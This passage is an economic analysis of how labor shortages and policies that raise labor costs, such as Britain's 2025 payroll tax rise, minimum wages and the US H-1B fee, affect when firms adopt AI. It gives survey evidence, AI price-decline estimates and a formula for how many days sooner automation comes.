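*Evidence on the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Carioli, Czarnitzki and Fernández, 2026) tests whether firms that could not find workers were more likely to adopt AI afterward. It uses a yearly survey of German manufacturers, utilities and business service firms. In 2018 the firms reported how many of their 2017 vacancies they had failed to fill, filled late, or filled with someone who lacked the right skills. About 37 percent of the 2,973 firms had at least one such vacancy, and these firms had five on average.

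The 2019 survey asked about AI. The researchers excluded firms that had adopted it before 2017, so that the labor shortage would precede adoption. Only 86 of the remaining firms, about 3 percent, had introduced AI. The share was 4.2 percent (about 46 firms) among firms with hard-to-fill vacancies and 2.1 percent (about 40 firms) among the others.

Large firms have more vacancies and also use more AI, so Carioli and colleagues adjusted for size, age, industry, research spending and other characteristics. After adjustment, a firm of average size with no hard-to-fill vacancies had a 2.4 percent chance of adopting AI. Five such vacancies raised that chance by 2.2 percentage points, nearly doubling it, while hiring five people raised it by only 0.2 points.

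The shortage could also be a result of AI, for instance if a firm planning an AI project advertises for programmers it cannot find. To account for this, the researchers used two instruments. One is the number of people who worked at bankrupt firms in the same district, since layoffs at those firms make hiring easier. The other is the average number of open vacancies in the same district and narrow industry, since competition for workers makes hiring harder. A 10 percent increase in hard-to-fill vacancies raises the chance of adopting AI by about 0.2 percentage points with these instruments, compared with 0.1 without them.

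The larger estimate depends on two instruments, and both have problems. Bankruptcies predict shortages only weakly, so the estimate comes almost entirely from local vacancies. But a local boom could increase both vacancies and AI adoption. If makers of inspection cameras in one district are growing fast, for example, they will advertise many jobs and may also adopt image recognition because it suits their product. The study adjusts for only 16 broad industries, so the estimate could reflect such a boom rather than a shortage. A statistical test showed no conflict between the two instruments, but that test is not very informative when one of them is this weak.

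### Which skills mattered

Having more hard-to-fill vacancies was clearly linked to AI only at firms that were recruiting people with academic qualifications or skills in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The survey records which qualifications a firm was looking for, not which jobs stayed empty, so some of these firms may have been short of drivers, for example, rather than engineers.

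Carioli and colleagues suggest that firms used AI to do some of the work of the highly educated people they could not hire. But firms recruiting engineers may simply have been the ones able to use AI. The researchers did not use their instruments in this part of the analysis, so the data fit both explanations. The second is plausible for 2018, when adopting AI often required specialists. About half of the 86 adopters used image recognition, about half used machine learning, and only 31 percent used software that processes language.

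Deng and colleagues found the opposite for robots at German plants outside manufacturing, where a shortage of skilled workers was associated with slightly less adoption. If both results are right, AI can replace some skilled work that robots cannot.

### From image recognition to chatbots

Carioli and colleagues combined the 2021, 2023 and 2025 surveys, which cover AI use from 2018 to 2024, to see whether the link lasted. Firms that had any hard-to-fill vacancy in 2017 were 4.2 percentage points more likely to report using AI in these surveys. The estimate was 4.3 points when the researchers excluded firms that already used AI in 2019. Having any shortage at all mattered more than the number of vacancies.

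The comparable estimate from the 2019 survey is 1.2 percentage points. The later estimate of 4.2 points is larger, but AI had also become more common, so the difference does not show that firms had become more sensitive to shortages. An increase of 1.2 points is about 40 percent of the original 3 percent adoption rate. If 15 percent of the firms used AI by the later surveys (a hypothetical figure), an increase of 4.2 points would be 28 percent of that rate.

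These later surveys do not isolate generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in the combined measure, a firm that adopted image recognition in 2019 counts the same as one that subscribed to a chatbot in 2024. The later estimates also do not use instrumental variables.

The effect probably still runs in the same direction, because AI can now do much more of an analyst's or programmer's work than in 2018, but its size has probably changed. When adopting AI meant a costly project, a labor shortage could determine whether a firm tried it. Now that a subscription is cheap, fully staffed firms adopt AI too, so a shortage may affect how much work firms give AI more than whether they use it.

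### Britain's payroll tax rise

British employers pay a payroll tax called National Insurance on each employee's earnings above a threshold. On April 6, 2025, the government raised the rate from 13.8 to 15 percent and lowered the threshold from £9,100 to £5,000 a year. The minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over also rose that month, by 6.7 percent to £12.21 an hour.

The lower threshold made the tax rise heaviest, in proportion, on low-paid jobs. Resolution Foundation (2025) calculates that it added 6.2 percent to the cost of a part-time worker earning £10,000. The same calculation gives much smaller increases for typical office salaries:

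| Yearly pay | Tax before | Tax after | Increase in labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £124 | £750 | 6.2% |
| £25,000 | £2,194 | £3,000 | 3.0% |
| £40,000 | £4,264 | £5,250 | 2.2% |
| £100,000 | £12,544 | £14,250 | 1.5% |

The table leaves out an allowance that reduces the tax for eligible employers. Including wage growth, a full-time minimum-wage worker cost 10.5 percent more to employ than a year earlier, and a worker on average earnings 6.4 percent more, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies.

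Yotzov, Bloom and colleagues (2025) report in *The expected impact of changes in National Insurance Contributions on UK firms* how 2,299 firms expected to respond to the tax rise. The Bank of England and two universities, which run the survey, later asked firms what they had done. The second column of figures comes from the Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025).

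| Response (firms could choose several) | Expected, November 2024 to January 2025 | Reported, August to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower profit margins | 62% | 64% |
| Higher prices | 56% | 37% |
| Fewer employees | 53% | 44% |
| Lower wages | 38% | 17% |
| Other | 9% | 12% |

Neither survey listed automation as a possible answer. A firm that replaced a bookkeeper with software would probably have chosen "fewer employees", so the 44 percent could include many firms that automated or almost none. In the year to November 2025, employment fell by 4.5 percent at firms that said they had cut staff because of the tax and grew by about 2.1 percent at other firms. The gap between the two groups widened from 2.9 percentage points a year earlier to 6.6. The Bank of England considers the tax an important cause of the slowdown but not necessarily the only one.

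### Plans to automate and actual spending

Other British surveys did ask about automation. The CIPD (2025), a professional body for human resources staff, surveyed more than 2,000 employers before the tax rise. Among those expecting higher employment costs, 42 percent planned to raise prices and 32 percent to reduce their workforce. The CIPD also reports that 21 percent planned to introduce or increase automation, such as AI.

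The British Retail Consortium's *National Insurance increase will force retailers to raise prices* describes the trade association's survey of finance chiefs at 52 leading retailers. Furniture News reports that 31 percent expected further automation. S&P Global's *UK companies expect significant impacts on prices and employment* (2025) reports that 32 percent of firms in June 2025 planned to invest in productivity because of the higher costs. That figure covers any investment in productivity, though some firms mentioned AI in their comments.

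| Survey | Planned more automation or productivity investment | Planned to cut investment |
|---|---|---|
| CIPD | 21% | 24% |
| BRC | 31% | 46% |
| S&P Global | 32% | 22% |

The last column matters because a firm that cuts investment has less money for automation. In the S&P Global survey, more firms planned to reduce capital spending over the next year than to increase it. Both the substitution and scale effects appear in these plans. Firms may have spared AI subscriptions because they require little capital.

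Accountancy Age's *Tax hikes drive UK businesses to bet on AI over new hires* (2025) reports that 57 percent of businesses surveyed were more likely to deploy AI than to hire because of rising employment costs. Pleo, which sells spending-management software, commissioned the survey. A firm could agree with the statement without planning to buy anything.

Firms often do not carry out such plans. The number of firms that lowered wages because of the tax was less than half the number that had expected to, so the share that automated may also be well below the share that planned to. The CBI (2025), a business lobby group, surveyed 407 firms that August and argued that higher employment costs had used up the money firms needed for investment. The CBI has an interest in this claim because it supports the group's case for lower costs, but the Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions*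 (2025) also reports that the bank's regional staff heard of weak investment plans.

The Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2026) reports that by March 2026 businesses were saying they planned to hire less because of weak demand, higher labor costs and increasing automation. This does not show that higher labor costs caused the automation. To test that, researchers would have to compare AI spending at firms with many low-paid part-time staff, which faced the largest proportional tax increase, with spending at similar firms that had few. No published study appears to have done this.

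### How many firms use AI

British firms were adopting AI quickly both before and after the tax rise. Among businesses with at least 10 employees, the share using it rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. The ONS describes the increase as steady, so there is no sign of a jump in April 2025, when the tax rose. The British Chambers of Commerce found a faster rise after the tax increase, from 35 percent of firms in 2025 to 54 percent in early 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). Better AI models could explain this acceleration just as well as the tax.

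Differences between industries also offer little support for the tax explanation. In June 2026, 58 percent of information and communication businesses used AI, compared with 13 percent in construction. Salaries in information and communication are relatively high, so the tax rise added a smaller percentage to labor costs there than in industries with many low-paid part-time workers.

American figures vary even more depending on how AI use is measured. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) cites Census Bureau surveys in which 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. But in a survey of senior executives, about 78 percent of American firms used AI in November 2025. Executives count any use anywhere in the company, while the Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank. Weighting by employment raises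 an earlier Census figure from 18 to 32 percent.

Businesses can also adopt AI without automating jobs. Only 10 percent of the British businesses that use AI say they use it extensively, according to the ONS. Among those using it to improve their operations, 6 percent report that it reduced their headcount and 63 percent report no change. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, found that most small and medium-sized businesses that use AI rely on general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. An employee may use such a tool to draft emails faster without handing over any task entirely.

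### Firms that replaced freelancers with AI

Spending records show replacement more clearly. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment data from Ramp, an American company that handles business expenses. It follows firms that hired freelancers through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and tracks their payments to OpenAI and Anthropic until the third quarter of 2025.

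Freelance websites' share of total spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in 2025, while the AI companies' share rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that had paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

Stevens then compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers with firms that had used them little. The heavy users cut freelance spending more and increased AI spending more. For each dollar they cut from freelance work, they spent about 3 cents more on AI. Firms with the next-highest reliance on freelancers spent 30 cents more. Stevens thinks the true value is between these two amounts.

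These figures don't show what it costs to get the same work done by AI, because they leave out the employees who write the prompts and check the results, and because a firm may have dropped some of the work altogether. Firms with unusually high freelance spending in early 2022 might also have cut back without AI, because one-off projects end. Stevens acknowledges that spending at the most exposed firms was already changing before ChatGPT. The websites are also a small part of the labor market, and their short individual contracts differ from ordinary employment, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out.

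This shift came from a new technology, not from higher labor costs, since freelancers had not suddenly raised their rates. If AI really costs between 3 and 30 cents per dollar of freelance work, a 10 percent change in freelancers' pay would hardly affect the decision to use it, because AI is already far cheaper for these tasks. Freelancers would have to cut their rates by at least 70 percent to compete, ignoring the cost of checking AI's work.

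### Low pay and Kenyan freelancers

Some freelancers do charge that much less. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi, Kenya, in 2024 and interviewed 20 of them. Latif argues that AI will take longer to replace workers like these because their low pay reduces what a client can save. Whether that is so depends on how cheap AI is. Suppose that an American freelancer charges $30 an hour and a Kenyan freelancer $5 for the same work:

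| AI cost per dollar of American freelance work | AI cost of an hour's work | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | $0.90 | AI |
| 30 cents | $9.00 | Kenyan freelancer |

Low pay protects the Kenyan freelancer in the second case but not in the first. As AI gets cheaper, the protection disappears.

Latif's evidence does not measure the delay. The survey covered freelancers' use of AI and their worries, not what clients paid for either option. It also reached only people still freelancing, so it would have missed anyone AI had already driven out. One customer support worker told Latif that an American employer had automated its replies to customers and moved her to handling the underlying requests. The company did not give her the medical and pension benefits its American staff received. It may have kept her because she cost little, but it still automated her old task.

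The poor quality of AI's work also delayed replacement. In March 2024, a web developer said clients had tried AI for writing and then returned to people because of its mistakes. By September, he was struggling to find similar development work.

### The mismatch between policy and AI

Most of the policies covered so far raise the cost of work that current AI cannot do. Highly educated and well-paid office workers are the most exposed to AI, according to research summarized in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). The ONS reports that 18 percent of British businesses with at least 10 employees use language models and 2 percent use robotics.

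| Policy | Work it makes more expensive or scarce | How much of it current AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | Mostly cooking, cleaning, serving and shop work | Little, apart from taking orders, answering calls and routine clerical work |
| Immigration enforcement | Mostly farm work, construction and other manual jobs | Very little without a robot |
| British payroll tax rise | All jobs, but low-paid part-time jobs most in proportion | Much of the office work, where costs rose least |
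| US fee for skilled-worker visas | Mostly programming and engineering | A large part |

Suppose a minimum wage increase makes a hotel's cleaners 10 percent more expensive. AI could do much of the bookkeeping, but the bookkeeper costs the same as before, so replacing the bookkeeper with AI saves no more than it did before the increase. If the hotel closes some rooms because of the higher cost, it has slightly less bookkeeping to automate.

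One argument against this, going back to Hicks, is that managers under pressure look for savings everywhere and may find some that would have been profitable even at the old prices. The hotel's owner might try AI bookkeeping for the first time because the cleaners' pay rose. In the CIPD survey, 37 percent of employers facing higher costs planned to become more efficient, so this may happen fairly often. But the higher costs only bring forward a change that was already profitable, and the owner might have learned about AI bookkeeping from a competitor a year later.

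### Policies that reach office work

A payroll tax applies to office workers, but Britain's increase added only about 2 percent to the cost of an employee earning £40,000. That changes the choice between an employee and AI only for tasks that AI already does at nearly the same cost. Raising the rate without changing the threshold would have spread the burden more evenly, but it would have added at most about 1 percent to labor cost.

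The American fee is much larger. In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new petition to bring in a worker from abroad on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers. The order was initially set to last one year. For a programmer who costs $150,000 a year, the fee adds about $33,000 a year, or 22 percent, if the programmer stays for three years, and 11 percent if the programmer stays for six.

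Employers can avoid the fee by recruiting someone already in the United States or by hiring abroad. Suppose the same programmer would cost $60,000 a year at the company's office in another country. The company would then compare AI with a $60,000 worker instead of one who costs $183,000 with the fee, so the policy could move the job abroad and make automation less attractive. Britta Glennon found in a 2024 study that American multinationals employed more people at their foreign offices after earlier limits on H-1B visas. Some multinationals also told the Bank of England that they preferred to invest outside Britain, partly because of British labor costs.

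AI may also reduce the demand for programmers abroad. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) finds that companies adopting GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, hired fewer technical workers but did not lose more of their staff. The reduction was less than 0.2 percent of the workforce per quarter and was concentrated in junior coding jobs. The study suggests that offshore teams could be more affected if companies give them mostly well-defined coding tasks. A company that moves such work abroad because of the visa fee might therefore automate it a few years later.

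The fee could even slow AI adoption at companies that need skilled people to use it. Kharazian and colleagues followed 21,559 American firms and found that those spending the most on AI per employee increased their workforce by about 10 percent over the two years after adoption, relative to similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. Engineering jobs grew too. This may be because growing firms buy more AI, but the result does not suggest that AI and engineers are always substitutes. In Britain, about 18 percent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees told the ONS that a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed their use of AI. A policy that makes engineers harder to hire raises such a business's costs if it operates without AI, but it also makes adopting AI more expensive.

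## What the cases imply for forecasts of AI adoption

Forecasts of AI adoption usually start from what AI can do and what it costs. If a government makes workers more expensive, a forecaster has to decide how much to change the estimated date when firms will automate each task. The table summarizes the evidence, including two cases (aging and the German vacancies) in which no policy caused the labor shortage.

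| Case | Labor made dearer or scarcer | Was a machine ready? | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the bracero program, 1964 | Seasonal harvest workers | For tomatoes and cotton, but not for lettuce, strawberries and several other crops | Machines' share of California's tomato harvest rose from 20% in 1965 to 70% in 1966; output fell in crops without a machine | One to two years for machines, three to four for the peak in patents |
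| US immigration enforcement since 2025 | Mainly farm and construction workers | For milking, but not for most fruit and vegetables | No measured rise in automation; 14% of surveyed California farmers cut production | Too early to know |
| Minimum wages in US factories | Low-paid production workers | Yes | About 8% more robot adopters for a 10% higher minimum, or roughly one firm in a thousand | Not measured |
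| Minimum wages in US restaurants and shops | Cashiers, servers and shop staff | Yes, for ordering and payment | No effect on kiosks at McDonald's; IT budgets up by about a fifth in another study | About a year for IT budgets |
| Aging workforces in 60 countries | Middle-aged production workers | Yes | 1.6 more robots per thousand workers for 10 extra points of aging | Firms partly acted before the shortage |
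| US tariffs, 2018 to 2026 | Factory work that moves from low-wage countries | In some industries | No major national increase after 2018; perhaps more robots in industries that import many components | Unclear |
| Hard-to-fill vacancies in Germany, 2017 | Mainly graduates and technical staff | Partly | Five such vacancies raised the chance of adopting AI from 2.4% to 4.6% | Up to two years |
| British payroll tax rise, 2025 | All employees, low-paid part-timers most | For much office work | Not measured | Not measured |

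Adoption rose clearly only where firms could buy a machine that already did the job. Elsewhere, firms produced less or, like California's sheep ranchers, had fewer people do the work. But a working machine was not enough to make labor costs matter, since McDonald's kiosks were probably worth buying at any American wage. Labor costs affect adoption most when a machine works, costs about as much as the workers it would replace and is not yet in wide use. The tomato harvester fit that description in 1964. An AI system for office work may fit it only briefly, because its cost changes quickly.

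The delays matter for the same reason. Growers took a year or two to switch to machines. If the cost of AI halves every year, it falls by 50 to 75 percent in that time, a much larger change than a 10 percent rise in labor cost.

### How much sooner a firm automates a task

The adoption threshold can be turned into a date. Suppose that the machine cost of a task is *c* today and falls by a share *d* every year, so that it is *c*(1 − *d*)ᵗ after *t* years. The firm automates the task once this cost has fallen to (1 − *v*)*w*, where *w* is the labor cost and *v* is the share of the worker's time needed to check the output. That takes

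*T* = ln[*c* / ((1 − *v*)*w*)] / −ln(1 − *d*) years.

If a policy raises labor cost by a share *p*, then (1 + *p*)*w* replaces *w*, which subtracts ln(1 + *p*) from the numerator. The firm therefore automates the task sooner by

ln(1 + *p*) / −ln(1 − *d*) years.

The number of days by which automation comes sooner does not depend on the machine cost, the wage or the checking time. It is the same for a task that AI does at twice the cost of a worker as for one that AI does at five times the cost.

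One task in the first example had a machine cost of $40. With a quarter of an hour of checking and a labor cost of $20, the firm automates that task when the machine cost falls to $15, which takes 516 days if the machine cost halves every year. At a labor cost of $22, the machine cost has to fall only to $16.50, which takes 466 days, so the higher labor cost brings automation forward by 50 days.

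| Rise in labor cost | Machine cost halves yearly | Falls 20% a year | Falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 days | 1.6 months | 3.4 months |
| 10% | 50 days | 5 months | 11 months |
| 25% | 4 months | 12 months | 25 months |

If a machine's cost falls by only 3 percent a year, a 30 percent rise in labor cost brings automation forward by more than eight years. If its cost never falls, the policy may determine whether firms automate at all. The same wage increase can therefore lead a farm to buy a harvester much earlier but barely change when an office starts using a language model, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from farm machinery to AI.

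### How fast AI and robots get cheaper

Developers charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 and $1 for GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). The price roughly halved each year, and Luna is a far better model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class.

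Estimates that allow for quality differ much more. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds that the cost has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models, and estimates that the price of a fixed level of capability falls by 71 percent a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an error range of about 10 to 59 percent.

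| What the price covers | Yearly fall | Effect of a 10% rise in labor cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score (Roodman) | 92% | 14 days sooner |
| Fixed capability on OpenRouter (Zhang and colleagues) | 71% | 28 days sooner |
| Fixed capability at list prices (Zhu) | 40% | 68 days sooner |
| Average price that OpenRouter's customers pay (Zhang and colleagues) | 17% | 6 months sooner |
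| List price of the same model from month to month (Zhu) | 7% | 16 months sooner |

The last two rows differ so much because a model's price rarely changes after its release. AI gets cheaper mainly when a new model offers more capability at a similar price. Firms that move to the cheapest adequate model every few months therefore get the fast decline, while firms that keep a model to avoid repeating the work of testing it and building software around it get almost none. OpenRouter's customers can switch by changing one line of text, but Zhang and colleagues note that large companies with tested systems probably move more slowly.

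The choice also depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.23-fold on a harder one. These tests do not resemble office tasks such as answering a supplier's complaint or closing a set of accounts.

A lower price per token doesn't necessarily mean a lower price per task, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Zhu could not show that the price of a completed task has fallen when quality is held constant. This doesn't refute Roodman, who measured the cost of reaching a given score and so counted the extra tokens. Zhu's task data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Roodman's cost estimates, and the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

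For tasks that AI can already do well enough, a reasonable working estimate seems to be that each 10 percent increase in labor cost brings adoption forward by two to ten weeks. The formula is least reliable if AI prices stop falling, which may have happened recently. Zhu finds no decline from January to July 2026, although seven months is a short period and the margin of error is wide.

Robot prices are less well documented than AI prices, and there seems to be no recent index comparable to those for AI. The purchase price is also only part of the cost. Suppose the robot makes up half the cost of an automated line, installation and programming make up the other half, and only the robot gets cheaper, by 20 percent a year. The line then gets 10 percent cheaper in the first year and less after that. A 10 percent rise in labor cost would bring the purchase forward by about 11 months, several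 times as long as for most AI tasks.

### Uneven price falls and temporary policies

The formula assumes that AI costs fall smoothly, but new models arrive on particular days. In Zhu's index, February and September 2025 together account for half of the decline. Suppose that the cost of AI halves every January 1 and stays the same in between. A 10 percent rise in labor costs then leads firms to automate, up to a year early, about 14 percent of the tasks they would otherwise have automated at the next price cut. It doesn't change the timing of the other 86 percent. If the rise comes just after a price cut, tasks are still automated 50 days earlier on average, but the formula is likely to be wrong for any single task.

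The adjustment also assumes that the policy lasts. If a court or a new government reverses a wage increase before a task reaches the threshold, the task's expected automation date returns to what it was before the increase. A forecaster who gives a policy an even chance of surviving should therefore roughly halve the adjustment for tasks still well short of the threshold, and reduce it further if firms must buy equipment they cannot resell.

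The adjustment is temporary in another sense, because firms that automate 50 days early would have automated anyway. The policy therefore adds to the number of automated tasks only during those 50 days. If firms hand AI another 4 percent of their tasks each year (a hypothetical figure), a 50-day lead keeps AI's share of tasks about half a percentage point higher than it would otherwise be. The lead grows only if labor costs keep rising faster than expected.

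### When AI is already much cheaper than a worker

Price no longer stops firms from using AI for many office tasks. The freelance spending records suggest that AI costs 3 to 30 cents for each dollar of work it replaces. Firms that still use people for these tasks may be waiting for AI to become more reliable, or may not have paid to connect it to their own systems.

Higher wages do little to speed up automation when workers must check and correct AI's output. Suppose that AI does an hour's task for $1. If labor costs $20 an hour, the firm saves money once checking and correcting the output takes less than 57 minutes. At $22 an hour, the limit is 57 minutes and 16 seconds. If better models cut the checking time by ten minutes a year, the wage rise brings automation forward by ten days. If checking takes as long as doing the task by hand, AI does not save money at any wage.

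Many jobs still have this problem. In November 2026 Epoch AI, the research organization that published Roodman's estimates, tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two that rank highest on its capability index. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee. This result does not rule out partial automation, because a model that falls short of that standard for a whole job can still do some of its tasks well.

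Integration costs make wages matter more. A firm has to link the AI to its records, test it, and train staff to supervise it, and it recovers this cost from the saving on each task. For example, an insurer would spend $600,000 on integration, and it invests only if it can recover that within two years. It pays clerks $30 an hour, and each claim takes half an hour to process, so a claim costs $15 by hand. With AI, a claim costs $3.50, which is 50 cents for the AI and $3 for a clerk to spend six minutes checking the result. The insurer saves $11.50 per claim. If labor costs rise by 10 percent, a claim costs $16.50 by hand and $3.80 with AI, and the saving grows to $12.70.

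| Claims a year | Yearly saving at $30 an hour | Time to recover $600,000 | Yearly saving at $33 an hour | Time to recover $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $57,500 | 10.4 years | $63,500 | 9.4 years |
| 25,000 | $287,500 | 2.1 years | $317,500 | 1.9 years |
| 100,000 | $1,150,000 | 6.3 months | $1,270,000 | 5.7 months |

Only the insurer with 25,000 claims changes its decision. The largest would have adopted AI anyway, and the smallest still has far too few claims for AI to be worthwhile. The wage rise leads insurers with between about 23,600 and 26,100 claims a year to adopt AI when they otherwise wouldn't have.

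Smaller insurers have to wait until integration gets cheaper. If its cost falls by 20 percent a year, the wage rise brings their adoption forward by a little over five months. Halving the price of the AI itself, from 50 to 25 cents per claim, would bring it forward by only 35 days, because the AI was already a small part of the cost. So where integration is the obstacle, *d* in the formula should be the rate at which integration gets cheaper, rather than the rate at which tokens do. The integration rate is much harder to find. AI that writes software should make integration cheaper, and Li and colleagues expect suppliers to spread development costs by selling the same system to many firms, but neither point gives a yearly figure.

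The kind of policy also matters, because a payroll tax would raise the cost of employing the engineers who do the integration, while a minimum wage would not. If engineers account for half of the $600,000 and also become 10 percent more expensive, integration costs $630,000, which cancels about half of the reduction in the payback period.

### How automation changes wages and machine costs in turn

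The discussion so far has covered only changes in labor costs caused by policy. Automation also affects wages, mostly in ways that discourage further automation.

San describes the simplest version of this feedback, in which scarce labor encourages labor-saving inventions, so AI that frees workers from their tasks makes labor more abundant and weakens the incentive to develop more AI. San cites Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) for the conclusion that this limits both the long-run growth of AI and the unemployment it causes. According to the timing formula, if AI lowers pay for a type of work by 5 percent and the cost of AI halves every year, firms automate the next task in that line of work 27 days later than they otherwise would. The effect is weak at that pace of improvement, but it would be stronger for robots, or if AI stopped getting cheaper.

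Employers can also gain from AI before they install it, because workers who ask for more than automation would cost risk losing the work. If AI does an hour's task for $15 and a worker needs a quarter of an hour to check the result, an employer has no reason to pay more than $20 an hour, the wage at which both options cost the same. If the cost of AI halves, the limit falls to $10. The explanation for farm wages after 1964 is similar, in that the cost of using machines limited what growers would pay.

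There are some signs that AI is having this effect. Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank, expects growing use of AI to weaken the position of workers in Europe, according to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026). *Study provides 'early evidence' that AI could be holding back US wage growth* (Hale, 2026) reports on research that points the same way in the United States. Lane's view is a forecast, and slow wage growth can have many causes. But if the threat is real, some of AI's effect will appear in pay but not in counts of firms that use AI.

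This gives a wage floor an effect that the formula leaves out. Suppose an employee earns the minimum wage of $15 an hour, and AI becomes able to do the work for the equivalent of $14. Without a minimum wage, the employee might keep the task by accepting $14, then $13 the next year. The minimum wage rules out those pay cuts, so the employer automates. A minimum wage can therefore bring automation forward by years if pay would otherwise have fallen, even if nobody has raised the minimum. Such cases may be uncommon, because most workers resist pay cuts and many would quit before accepting one. They are most likely in low-paid clerical and telephone work, where AI is capable and pay is already close to the minimum.

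In Esposito and Zhang's model, wider use of AI also raises the price of computing, because all firms draw on the same limited supply. If a national policy raises labor costs by 10 percent and the extra demand makes AI 2 percent more expensive, the policy brings adoption forward by 40 days instead of 50. A policy in one American state would not noticeably affect the price of computing.

Inventions have the opposite effect, since expensive labor in a few large countries can make machines cheaper everywhere. Suppose this makes a robot's cost fall by 21 percent a year instead of 20. A factory that would buy the robot at half its current price then buys it two months sooner, even in a country that has not changed its policies. A factory that would buy it only at a quarter of its current price buys it four months sooner. A local wage rise moves both dates by the same amount, so over long periods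 induced invention can matter more than the direct effect of the policy. Induced invention is less likely to matter for general-purpose AI models, which developers are already racing to improve for customers worldwide.

### Adjusting a forecast

A forecast should start from how much a policy raises the cost of employing people to do a particular task, which is often less than the headline figure. California raised its fast-food minimum wage by 25 percent, which would bring automation forward by four months if the cost of AI halves every year. Actual pay rose by 7 to 11 percent, which implies 36 to 55 days. Most of the policies covered here raise labor costs even less for tasks that AI can do, because they mainly affect manual work.

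The second step is to identify what is keeping the task from being automated. The table gives rough adjustments for a lasting 10 percent rise in labor cost.

| State of the task | Adjustment to the forecast date |
|---|---|
| Firms already use AI for it | None, though they may automate more of it |
| AI works but costs about as much as a worker, or somewhat more | Two to ten weeks sooner |
| AI is cheap, but integration has not paid for itself | About five months sooner if integration gets 20% cheaper a year |
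| AI makes too many mistakes | About ten days sooner if checking time falls by ten minutes a year |
| The task needs a robot that is on sale | Five to eleven months sooner if its full cost falls 10% to 20% a year |
| No suitable machine exists | No change for several years; expect less output, and perhaps more invention |

These adjustments are for an average firm and come from arithmetic and price data. No study has yet measured such a speed-up in AI adoption. A law that restricts the use of AI in an occupation could easily outweigh all of these adjustments.

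Some policies that raise labor costs should make a forecast of automation later, not earlier. In the earlier example, the American visa fee raised the yearly cost of a foreign programmer from $150,000 to $183,000. If the cost of AI halves every year, a company that still hires in the United States automates a coding task about three and a half months sooner because of the fee. If the company instead hires the same person abroad for $60,000, it automates the task about 16 months later than it would have without the fee. A forecast for skilled office work should therefore start with whether employers can move the job abroad.

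Ordinary surveys of AI use are unlikely to detect adjustments of this size. The share of British businesses using AI has grown by about 8 percentage points a year. The 2025 payroll tax rise added 3 percent to the cost of an employee earning £25,000. If the cost of AI halves every year, 16 days of that decline change the cost of labor relative to AI by the same amount. If the tax rise brought all adoption forward by 16 days, it added less than 0.4 percentage points to the share of firms using AI. To detect a gap that small reliably, a survey would need roughly 280,000 firms that faced the increase and as many that did not. The steady rise in the official figures therefore rules out a large effect from the tax, but not a small one.

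Monthly records of what each firm spends on AI would be more useful than a yearly question about whether it uses any. Researchers could link these records to payrolls and compare firms that have many employees earning close to a wage floor with firms that have few. They would also need to track pay, since the threat of automation can lower wages even when a firm buys no AI, and to record how long employees spend checking AI's work. An effect is most likely to be visible in jobs like answering calls or processing routine forms, where pay is low and AI is already good enough to do the work.

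Employment figures are a poor measure of AI adoption. Esposito and Zhang looked at American job gains and losses up to the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries where language models could do more of the work and those where they could do less. In their model, an AI improvement cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent if it arrives all at once, but by only about a quarter of a percent if it spreads over seven years. The model therefore predicts no visible effect, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment at all. Job losses at existing firms also tend to appear in the statistics earlier than hiring by new ones, so a forecaster who sees employment fall after a wage increase should wait for several years of data before attributing a lasting loss to automation.

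## Political backlash and the policies it produces

Automation may affect government policy, which forecasts of AI adoption usually take as given. People who lose work to machines can vote, and politicians offer them measures that change the cost of labor or of machines. Both supporters and opponents of these measures argue that expensive labor speeds up automation.

### JD Vance's case against cheap labor

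Some politicians welcome the automation that scarce labor brings. Vance (2025), in *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit*, told technology companies that cheap labor is "a crutch that inhibits innovation". He said companies had obtained it by moving factories to poorer countries and by employing immigrants. He would not say whether raising the minimum wage was wise, but he mentioned the argument that it brings more kiosks to McDonald's, and said it was good for companies to innovate when they lack cheap labor. He presented tariffs, the crackdown on illegal immigration and tax breaks for equipment as parts of one program.

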